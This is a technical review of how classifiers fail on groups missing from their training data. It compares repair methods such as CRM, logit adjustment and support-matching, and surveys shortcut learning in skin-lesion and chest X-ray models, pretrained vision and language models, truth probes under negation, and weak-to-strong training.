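
### Scores, and methods that only remove the correlation

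The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over runs in which each group is deleted in turn. For NICO++, it gives accuracy with the one set of groups already missing from the data. Two columns are for logit correction and supervised logit adjustment, which change the classifier's scores according to how common each group is in training.

| Data set | Logit correction | Supervised logit adjustment | CRM | CRM without bias correction | CRM, no group deleted |
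|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 57.4 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 58.9 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 58.7 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.3 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 30.4 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 65.7 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 70.0 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 33.0 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 39.0 |

CRM had the highest score on every data set, though its lead on NICO++ was within the variation between runs. ERM averaged only 7.5% on MultiNLI and 39.0% on CelebA. On the version of CelebA with five attributes, CRM led the next-best method by 28.9 points.

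CRM's gains over ERM were largest where ERM scored lowest. With blond women missing from CelebA, ERM scored 4.0% and CRM 73.3%. With blond men missing, they scored 27.7% and 88.0%. CRM did not help where ERM already did well. It scored 2 points lower than ERM when non-blond men were missing, and 7 points lower when indoor cats were missing from MetaShift. Any good method would probably show some of this pattern, because a low score leaves more room for improvement.

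The three MultiNLI deletions that had reduced the scores of both ERM and group DRO to almost nothing are a harder test. CRM scored 31.0%, 63.5% and 50.0% on them, well above both methods but also well below the 74.7% it reached with every group present. Language may not fit the additive assumption, or too few examples of the affected label may remain for CRM to learn that label's energy well.

Removing the bias correction lowered performance by 9 to 28 points. The corrected and uncorrected versions use the same kind of classifier and differ only in one number per group. On Waterbirds, choosing those four numbers properly improved performance by 23 points. The network's energies therefore already contained much of the information needed to classify the missing group, and the errors came from comparing groups on the wrong scale.

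Logit adjustment tests the explanation in a different way, because it does not assume additive energies and uses no images of the missing group. In its simplest form, it adds the logarithm of $P^{tr}(y \mid a)$ to the score for each label during training and leaves it out afterwards. For purple digits, the added terms are $\log 1 = 0$ for "two" and $\log 0 = -\infty$ for "four". The adjusted model gets every purple two right before it has learned anything, so purple twos have no influence on the network, and it has to learn from the green digits, where only shape is useful.

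This removes the reward for the rule "purple means two" without adding any information about purple fours. On Waterbirds it worked almost as well as CRM, raising worst-group accuracy from ERM's 43.0% to 77.3%. So most of the recoverable loss in accuracy there came from the misleading correlation among the groups present, and the bird features the network learned on one background largely worked on the other. It was much less successful on CelebA, where the two versions scored 21.0% and 21.3% with blond women missing.

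### Labels for the missing group

Kehrenberg and colleagues trained a group DRO model on the faces using the true labels of the deployment set. Its worst-attribute accuracy of about 0.91 is a rough upper limit for repairs, and the gap between it and ERM's worst-attribute accuracy is the most a repair could be expected to recover. The next table shows how much of that gap other methods recovered.

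| Missing group | Group DRO without the deployment set | Support-matching, no balancing | Support-matching, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 53% | 78% | 94% |
| Smiling men | 36% | 66% | 91% |
| Non-smiling women | 41% | 66% | 95% |
| Non-smiling men | 30% | 51% | 92% |

The first column gives a reason not to credit support-matching with its whole gain over ERM, since Group DRO recovered between a third and a half of the loss on the faces by using the original labelled images differently. On the digits, Group DRO recovered nothing and support-matching recovered nearly all of the loss. So the purple fours required new information, while part of the problem with the faces was how ERM weighed the information it already had.

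In the last column, support-matching used the true groups only to draw balanced bags, and the classifier never received a label for any deployment image. Balancing the bags this way helped almost as much as training a classifier on all the labels. The remaining weakness of support-matching on faces is therefore mostly in the clustering, and better clusters could in principle close most of the gap to the fully labelled model. That model isn't a strict upper limit, because group DRO may not be the best use of the labels.

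The census experiment on employment and disability supports the same conclusion. Support-matching with balanced bags had a higher median worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining, even though the retraining used labels from the deployment set.

### What each repair has to know

The repairs differ in what a developer would need to have or to believe:

| Repair | Attribute labels in training | Further data | Further assumption |
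|---|---|---|---|
| Support-matching | yes | unlabelled images of every group | the number of groups, or a deployment set with nearly balanced labels |
| GEORGE, as adapted | yes | unlabelled images of every group | clusters accurate enough to serve as labels |
| DivDis | no | unlabelled images and a few labels | the competing rules give independent answers on the unlabelled images |
| Logit adjustment | yes | none | the core feature works the same way for every attribute value |
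| CRM | yes | none | additive energies and linked training groups |
| Group DRO with full labels | yes | labelled images of every group | none about the missing group |

Most of these repairs require someone to have noticed and recorded the attribute. Mahajan and colleagues name this as a key limitation of CRM. It matters because a developer who knows that purple fours are missing might collect some instead. DivDis avoids the requirement, but someone must be able to tell which of its heads is right.

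When support-matching failed with a single-image discriminator or with bad clusters, the information it needed was available but training didn't extract it, so these failures don't count against the explanation. In two other cases, the swapped solution with no purple digits in training and the two opposite groups in CRM, a better optimiser would not help because the data and assumptions fit more than one answer.

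The successes also can't show which repair is better, because the two main papers share only one task, NICO++, where there was little to repair. Kehrenberg and colleagues didn't test support-matching on Waterbirds, and Mahajan and colleagues didn't test CRM on coloured digits. Both papers used CelebA, but they predicted different labels.

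## Missing combinations in medical data

Researchers created most of the gaps described so far by deleting a group from a complete data set. Medical data can have the same gaps by accident, because developers often train on whatever images hospitals, journals and earlier studies have published. If the images of ill and healthy patients come from different places, any difference between those places can predict the diagnosis. Delzer and Bender mention pneumonia networks that relied on hospital-specific markers and cancer networks that relied on a laboratory's staining.

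### Coloured patches in skin images

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large archive of skin-lesion photographs. Some of them show a colour calibration chart, which looks like a coloured oval patch. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 21,804 images and found patches next to almost half of the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones:

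| | Patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | 8,973 | 10,325 |
| **Malignant** | 0 | 2,506 |

The data contain no malignant lesions with a patch. The digit experiment has the same kind of gap, with "two" in place of "benign" and purple ink in place of a patch. If both diagnoses carry equal weight in training, the correlation between patch and diagnosis is about 0.55, close to the 0.58 for the digits. The missing combination could easily occur in a clinic, where the photographer may not know the diagnosis yet.

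Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, had already trained a network on this archive. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted the patches, but the problem barely showed in its test scores. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random malignant image higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.93, as did one trained without the patched images. On test images without patches, the first scored 0.87 and the second 0.88. Neither test could have revealed the failure, because neither contained a malignant lesion with a patch. Their repair, which penalises a network for using the patches, scored slightly higher, but for the same reason those scores don't show whether it works on the missing group.

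Nauta and colleagues created the missing group artificially. They cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into malignant ones, then discarded any image in which a patch covered part of the lesion, leaving 361 images. They also used a second network to paint skin over the patches in benign photographs, and trained another classifier on a training set with every patch painted over. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier got right.

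| Test images | Ordinary classifier | Trained with patches painted over |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, original | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Malignant, patch added | 19.1 | 51.2 |
| Benign with patch, original | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Benign with patch, patch painted over | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Benign without patch | 53.7 | 58.6 |

Adding a patch made the ordinary classifier miss 251 of the 361 cancers it would otherwise have caught. Painting skin over the same area did not have this effect, so the patch itself caused the misses, not the loss of what it covered.

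The second classifier had no patches in its training set, so a patch was a missing attribute value for it. Its recall on malignant lesions still fell by 33 points, perhaps because the patches were unfamiliar, as Nauta and colleagues suggest. An unfamiliar object can therefore reduce recall considerably without any correlation in the training data. The ordinary classifier's recall fell by 70 points, and the 37-point difference is a better rough estimate of the harm from the missing combination than the full 70.

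The ordinary classifier was 46 points more accurate on benign lesions with a patch than on those without, but painting over the patch removed only 21 of those points. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often next to lesions that are clearly benign anyway. Natural data can mix two causes in this way, which Kehrenberg and colleagues avoided by colouring their digits at random.

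The repair may also have introduced a weak shortcut, since all the painted-over training images were benign. When the researchers painted over random areas of images without patches, the second classifier's recall on malignant lesions fell by 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary one. They saw no strong bias towards classifying painted-over images as benign, but a more capable network might learn to recognise painted-over areas.

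Not every network trained on such images collapses. The one Le and colleagues tested did about as well on malignant lesions with a pasted patch as on those without one, even before its repair. It is unclear why the two results differ so much.

### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, few chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public, so many developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from a repository of figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single hospital in the United States. The source of an image therefore determined its label. The data included no X-rays of COVID-19 patients from that hospital and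 none of people without COVID-19 from the online repository.

The researchers trained networks on these images and then tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers measured performance by AUC, so "half" presumably refers to the part of the AUC above 0.5.

This result doesn't directly measure recall on either missing group, because the Spanish hospitals were new sources. An experiment with edited images comes closer to doing so. X-rays carry small text markers showing the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the two collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they instead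 swapped random patches of the same size, none of 1,000 swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

These edits show that the networks used the markers and the patients' position, but not how much of the lost performance each explains. The collections also differed in the direction of the X-ray beam and the brightness at the image borders. The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease. When a separate network altered negative images to look positive, it changed the lungs as well as the markers.

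Choosing more similar sources did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, which came from one region and one research team, and performance again dropped sharply when they tested the networks on the first data set. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times, so source and label were still completely correlated. The researchers also point out that this correlation rules out fixes that hide the source from the network.

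Testing at a new hospital can miss such shortcuts. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass the external test.

Age caused a similar problem in other studies. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, reviewed 61 papers on detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest images, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen of the papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as a control group. When all the controls are young children and the COVID-19 patients are adults, the data contains no adults without COVID-19 and no children with it, so a network can do well by telling children from adults. Forty-seven of the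 61 papers tested only on data from the same source as the training data, so most of them could not have detected this kind of shortcut.

Roberts and colleagues argue that these models probably detect age, but they did not test this. They cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the images. A network could still identify the source collection with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. So the images contain enough information for the shortcut, though this alone doesn't prove that a given diagnostic network uses it.

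In another project, described in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, doctors found the age gap by looking at explanation maps. The maps marked areas around the shoulder as important, and the doctors recognised growing bone there, which differs between children and adults. The team then checked the data and found that all the "normal" and "viral pneumonia" images showed children, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly older adults. DeGrave and colleagues also saw highlighted shoulders but attributed them to the patients' position, so a map of this kind shows where to look but not what the network has learned.

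The problem affects some data sets more than others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 data sets with networks built to detect particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, an early public data set that computer scientists assembled, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three, which medical professionals curated, showed no such difference, though they could still contain shortcuts the detectors were not built to find. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically useful COVID-19 models, and notes that adding data does not necessarily help.

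These models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors likely used them rarely or never in patient care, partly because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Training on one sex or on adults only

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) studied a missing attribute value, one of the four situations in the opening table. They trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases from X-rays of only men or only women, and tested each network on both sexes. The men's and women's training sets had the same number of images and the same number of cases of each disease. A network trained on men had no women in its training data, so it could not learn to associate being a woman with being healthy.

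Across 20 random splits of the data, networks consistently did worse on the sex missing from training. The same happened with other network designs and in a second collection of X-rays. When the less common sex made up a quarter of the training images, AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with balanced data. A network trained on equal numbers of images from each sex did about as well on each as a network trained on that sex alone.

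These drops in AUC are less severe than the collapse on purple fours, but AUC may understate the harm. Larrazabal and colleagues calculated it separately for each sex, and it depends only on how the network ranks patients. If a network scored every woman too low by the same amount, the ranking among women and their AUC would not change. But with one cut-off for all patients, the network would miss more of the women who were ill.

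Children are missing or nearly missing from much more data. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, found that children made up under 1% of patients (4,558 of 489,743) in the public data sets with usable age records. The researchers then trained networks on mostly adult X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart and tested them on healthy children aged ten or under. The younger the children, the more often the networks wrongly classified their hearts as enlarged (a correlation with age of −0.93). Matching the contrast of the images did not fix this.

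The network probably fails here because the core feature has a different meaning in the missing group, not because the network learned a shortcut. Young children's hearts are larger relative to the chest, so a ratio that indicates disease in an adult can be normal in a child. Even a network that ignored every irrelevant cue and measured the heart perfectly would need to know the patient's age. All the children in the test were healthy, so the experiment did not measure recall on children with enlarged hearts.

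A network trained on adults can be useful for children when the signs of disease are more alike in both groups. *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics* reports this for pneumonia in children aged one to five. Experts selected and labeled the adult images, and the researchers found it important to separate the chest from the rest of the image so that the network relied on the right area.

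### Harder images and noisier labels

A model can do worse on one group of patients for reasons other than gaps in the training data. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, distinguish between a model that does worse on a group than it could and a diagnosis that is harder in that group for any model. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast tissue, whose shadow on an X-ray can hide signs of lung disease from radiologists as well as models. If women's X-rays are harder to read, collecting more of them will not fully remove the difference in performance.

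Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested the breast-tissue explanation on the two collections that Larrazabal and colleagues had used. They concluded that peculiarities of the data sets, rather than anatomy, were the main cause of the differences between men and women, but found that unequal numbers of men and women were not the only cause.

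A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks used the drain as a sign of the disease. They did worst on pneumothorax patients without a drain and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. The first group matters most in practice because it includes patients whom nobody has treated yet. Both groups were present in the data, so the problem was a misleading correlation rather than a missing combination.

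A shortcut based on drains can look like a difference between the sexes. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that drains and heart-monitor wires were present in different proportions of men and women, and that balancing the test data for these objects made performance equal for both sexes. To study this pattern, they built artificial data sets in which an attribute agreed with the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. On such data, a network that used only the attribute would be 15 percentage points more accurate on the first sex, even though it did not use sex. They also found that applying a repair to the wrong groups can be worse than applying none.

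The labels may also be wrong. Larrazabal and colleagues based their main results on NIH ChestX-ray14, in which software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. In their second collection, they counted uncertain findings as negative. If label errors are more common for one sex, a network can appear less accurate for that sex even when it is right about the patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) add in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that a biased model may also seem fair. A random split gives the test data the same faults as the training data, so the model may agree with the biased labels.

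These objections are weaker against the COVID-19 and skin studies. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether a positive label meant something different in Spain, where some patients had tested positive without visible signs on their X-rays. When they relabelled the Spanish images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19, the drop in performance remained. The skin experiment used the same 361 malignant lesions before and after the researchers added patches, so neither the difficulty of the lesions nor errors in their labels can explain the drop.

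That comparison still relies on pasted patches, and the second classifier's losses show that pasting alone can do harm. Real photographs of malignant lesions with patches would be better evidence. Fifty would be enough to confirm a collapse, since the standard error at a true recall of 19% would be about 6 points, small enough to distinguish it clearly from 89%, but they would be too few to detect a drop of five points.

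## Pretrained and language models

Many classifiers start from a network pretrained on a large general collection of images or text. The developer then fine-tunes the network, which means training it further on a smaller data set for the task at hand. A combination missing from the fine-tuning data could be common in the pretraining data, so the network may have already seen it.

Ordinary pretraining did not prevent the failures described so far. ImageNet has many photographs of birds, probably including some ducks on grass, yet networks pretrained on it scored 38% on their worst group when the Waterbirds training set had no birds on the "wrong" background. BERT, a pretrained language model, failed almost completely when Mahajan and colleagues deleted a large group from MultiNLI. These models may still have been pretrained on too little data, or on the wrong data.

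### Larger and more varied pretraining data

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers of the same design, each pretrained on a different dataset. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, ImageNet-21K has 14 million in almost 22,000 categories, and SWAG has 3.6 billion public Instagram pictures with their hashtags as labels. The table gives ERM's worst-group accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds, NICO++ and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert.

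| Pretraining data | Waterbirds | NICO++ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 49.4 | 33.3 | 40.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | 69.9 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| SWAG | 82.7 | 50.0 | 52.5 |

Scores on Waterbirds rose by 33 points with no change to the fine-tuning data. But the smallest groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert are rare rather than missing. Only NICO++ has missing groups, and its scores are hard to trust because many of them, across different networks, are exactly 33.3, 40.0 or 50.0, which suggests that the worst group has only a handful of test images.

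The trend had exceptions. With a ResNet-50 instead of the transformer, pretraining on ImageNet-21K rather than ImageNet-1K raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.0% to 74.5% but lowered it on CheXpert from 59.2% to 45.3%. Starting from CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions, gave 26.5% on Waterbirds, lower than starting from ImageNet-1K. On the CivilComments texts, the language model RoBERTa scored lower than BERT (61.0% against 65.6%), although it was pretrained on much more text.

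CLIP scored poorly on Waterbirds mainly because the classifier that ERM fitted on top of its features relied too much on the background. The features themselves represented the birds well enough. In a version of the test that allowed group labels, ordinary fine-tuning of the same network scored 40.4%, and retraining only its last layer raised the score to 78.2%.

A model can also classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. A developer describes each category in words, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and the model picks the description whose representation is closest to that of the image. Because there is no fine-tuning set that could lack a group, any bias comes from pretraining or from the wording of the descriptions. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194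 public models this way, on hair colour in CelebA and car type in UrbanCars. UrbanCars is a harder set in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model.

Worst-group accuracy rose with the size of the pretraining set on both tasks, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. Its correlation with the number of parameters was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average, though they did better in almost half of the comparisons. Data selection also seemed to matter, as models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7%, while those trained on an unfiltered one of similar size averaged 54.1%. The two averages come from different models, so some of the gap may be due to their design. Overall accuracy predicted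 worst-group accuracy poorly, since three models within about two points of each other on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

### Combinations held out of fine-tuning

Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, ran a test closer to the purple-four one. They made pictures of single objects in eight colours and four shapes, fine-tuned three models on some of the 32 combinations, and tested them on others. Every colour and every shape appeared in the fine-tuning data. The models were CLIP, ViLT (an older vision-language model), and a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each model had to choose among all 32 combinations, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent.

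| Model | Held-out pairs, before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned pairs, after | Held-out pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.4 | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| ViLT | 44.9 | 94.7 | 77.2 |
| Stable Diffusion classifier | 60.0 | 97.2 | 99.5 |

None of the models collapsed, but ViLT had the largest drop and scored only 63.5% on a second set of held-out pairs. For example, it would call a cyan cone a blue cone, although it had seen cyan on other shapes.

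This test is easier than the one with coloured digits because the label is the pair of colour and shape, so a model has to predict both. The digit networks had to predict only the digit, and could do so from colour. A test where the models predicted only the shape, with colour as a misleading cue, would be more informative.

In the first column of the table, CLIP named 87.4% of the held-out objects correctly before any fine-tuning, so those combinations were probably not new to it. This can't be checked directly because CLIP's pretraining data are proprietary. Uselis and colleagues instead counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size, and found that most of the possible pairs never do. They give "melted apple" and "tiny seat" as examples of pairs that are rare or absent. The collection may still contain such pictures, since a photograph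 of a tiny seat might have the caption "dollhouse furniture".

For models pretrained on web-scale data, "missing" can usually mean only that a combination is absent from the fine-tuning data. This makes successes on held-out combinations harder to interpret than failures. A model that succeeds may be combining what it learned separately, or the combination may have appeared in its pretraining data. If the model fails, pretraining did not make up for the gap, whether or not it included the combination.

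Uselis and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the frozen features of four pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. All four did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, but they still improved when the classifier's training data covered more combinations. Pretraining therefore reduced the need for varied data but did not remove it. CLIP's features were best for colour and DINOv2's for shape.

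Their networks without pretraining had features that they did not use properly. When training covered about half of the combinations, these networks still made many mistakes on the rest. But a new linear classifier, fitted to the same features with examples of every combination, identified both properties almost perfectly.

A different network design may also help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and argue that general-purpose designs lack the built-in assumptions needed to generalize to unseen combinations. Their design improved accuracy by 23.4% over the baselines.

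### Sentence pairs that share their words

The best-known language studies of this problem, from 2019 and 2020, concern natural language inference, the MultiNLI task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", though both contain the same words.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could account for them and still keep the rule that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. The researchers then used templates to create HANS, a set of 30,000 test pairs with the same word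 overlap. The second sentence follows in half of them.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, BERT and three models without pretraining almost always answered that the second sentence follows from the first. Accuracy on the half of the pairs where it doesn't follow was below 10% in most cases, and BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap two nouns, such as "the judge" and "the lawyer". Human volunteers were about equally accurate on both halves, so the pairs that don't follow were not simply harder.

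McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT probably could tell subjects from objects, because another researcher had found it was good at matching verbs with their subjects. They think MultiNLI lacked the examples BERT needed to learn how that knowledge bears on inference.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why later models did better on HANS, where a constant answer scores 50%. BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, pretrained BERT 62.5% after longer fine-tuning, and the large version of RoBERTa 77.1%. They counted 727 sentence pairs in the training set that share all their words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. To test whether these pairs explained the improvement, they removed pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow, starting with those that had the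 largest share of words in common. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a comparable drop.

So pretraining had made the models better at learning from a few counterexamples, and most of the advantage disappeared without those examples. However, the removal was fairly imprecise. If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, it comes to about 25,000 pairs, most of which shared only some of their words.

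The closest parallel to purple fours is a smaller experiment by McCoy and colleagues. They added HANS-like sentence pairs to the training data but withheld certain kinds. In one withheld kind, the first sentence is passive and implies the second, as in "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". BERT scored 0% on this kind after training on the added data, which still included passives that do not imply the second sentence. With MultiNLI alone, it had almost always been right about pairs where the first sentence implies the second, though probably because the sentences shared words, so the new data seem to have replaced one wrong rule with another. MultiNLI may contain a few passives of the withheld kind, so the group may not have been strictly missing.

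BERT still did well on withheld pairs that open with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably", for which the added data had no misleading near-copies.

The HANS scores are dated. BERT's large version has 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and people now usually give a language model such a task as a written instruction instead of fine-tuning it on MultiNLI. The experiment with passives may still be relevant, because fine-tuning a newer model on a narrow set of examples can create the same kind of gap.

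### True and false statements with "not"

Research on newer language models makes it easier to separate what a model represents from what a classifier uses. Researchers leave the language model unchanged, feed it true and false statements, and record its activations, the numbers its layers compute. They then train a small classifier to tell true from false using only those numbers.

Earlier classifiers of this kind had learned only from affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and failed on statements with "not". Since the training data had no negated statements at all, this is a missing attribute value, like a training set without any purple digits. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with a simple model of the activations:

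$$\mathbf{a} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\, \mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\, \mathbf{t}_P$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The vector $\mathbf{t}_G$ is a general truth direction, and $\mathbf{t}_P$ is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation.

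The product $\tau p$ has a plain meaning. It is $+1$ exactly when the claim would be true without the "not":

| | Claim without "not" is true | Claim without "not" is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative** | true statement | false statement |
| **Negated** | false statement | true statement |

In the top row, the statement is true exactly when the bare claim is true. So although the gap is a missing value of the attribute "not", it makes the two things a classifier might learn completely correlated.

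The model also predicts how bad the failure will be. Among affirmative statements, the average true one differs from the average false one by $2(\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P)$. Suppose the classifier scores statements along the direction $\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P$. Among negated statements, the gap between the average scores of true and false ones is then

$$(\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P) \cdot 2(\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P) = 2\left(\lVert \mathbf{t}_G \rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{t}_P \rVert^2\right)$$

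If the two directions are equally strong, the classifier is guessing. If $\mathbf{t}_P$ is stronger, it ranks false statements above true ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this pattern inside a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained a separate classifier on affirmative statements at each of the model's 32 layers. In layers 4 to 10, AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that the classifiers almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, $\mathbf{t}_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $\mathbf{t}_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, $\mathbf{t}_G$ accounted for more than $\mathbf{t}_P$, and the classifiers worked well on negated statements despite being trained only on affirmative ones.

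The mistake seems to be less common with more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on eight Llama models and six topics. Classifiers trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on no topic in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper counts any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and uses only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result.

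These classifiers clearly depend on what the model learned in pretraining. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, they could barely separate true from false affirmative statements, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 instead of 1.0. Pretraining does not guarantee that a classifier picks the general direction, and the dependable remedy is to train it on both affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues reached about 94% accuracy that way on topics the classifier had not seen. *Social Priors* (2026) applies their method to a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and reports an AUC of 1.0 for both affirmative and negated statements.

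### Labels from a weaker model

A pretrained model can also inherit a gap from another model. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model (the teacher) learns from a small labelled set and then labels a larger set, which is used to train a stronger model (the student). Researchers study this partly as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The student is often more accurate than its teacher.

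Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked how this changes when one group is rare. Let $m_\ell$, $m_u$ and $m_t$ be the rare group's share of the labelled data, the unlabelled data and the test data. In the simplest case of their theory, the unlabelled data are plentiful and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. The student's improvement over the teacher is then proportional to

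$$k + D\left[(m_t - m_\ell)^2 - (m_u - m_\ell)^2\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of group-related features the teacher uses and $D$ measures how far apart the groups are in those features. If the rare group makes up 40% of the labelled data, 10% of the unlabelled data and half of the test data, this comes to $k - 0.08D$. The student is then worse than its teacher whenever $D$ is more than 12.5 times $k$. If the unlabelled share is also 40%, the student always improves.

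Setting $m_\ell = 0$ and testing only on the missing group gives $k + D(1 - m_u^2)$, which is largest when the unlabelled data also lack the group. In support-matching, by contrast, unlabelled purple fours repaired nearly the whole failure. The results differ because support-matching pairs purple fours with other fours, while a teacher trained without purple fours will probably label them "two". These labels give the student direct evidence for the wrong rule.

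Experiments on four image data sets agreed with the theory. Liu and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only the final classifiers. When the labelled data were balanced, the student's advantage grew as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the labelled data had their original skew, the student had an advantage if the unlabelled data were equally skewed, but it shrank as the rare group's share of the unlabelled data rose to a half. Average accuracy followed the same pattern on ImageNet-9, whose original training set had no unusual pairings of object and background. The researchers didn't report worst-group accuracy for ImageNet-9 because it has no clearly defined worst group.

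The theory fits rare groups better than missing ones. In the theory, all errors come from noise in a limited number of labels, so they vanish as the labelled set grows, even if that set never contains the rare group. But more images of the other groups would not help with purple fours.

Liu and colleagues also propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a lighter penalty for confident disagreement with the teacher. When the teacher is skewed and the unlabelled data is balanced, the confident examples include fewer from the rare group, so they probably have fewer wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21% relative to plain weak-to-strong training. But the method works partly by leaving out rare-group images, which a developer with a missing group would most want labelled correctly.
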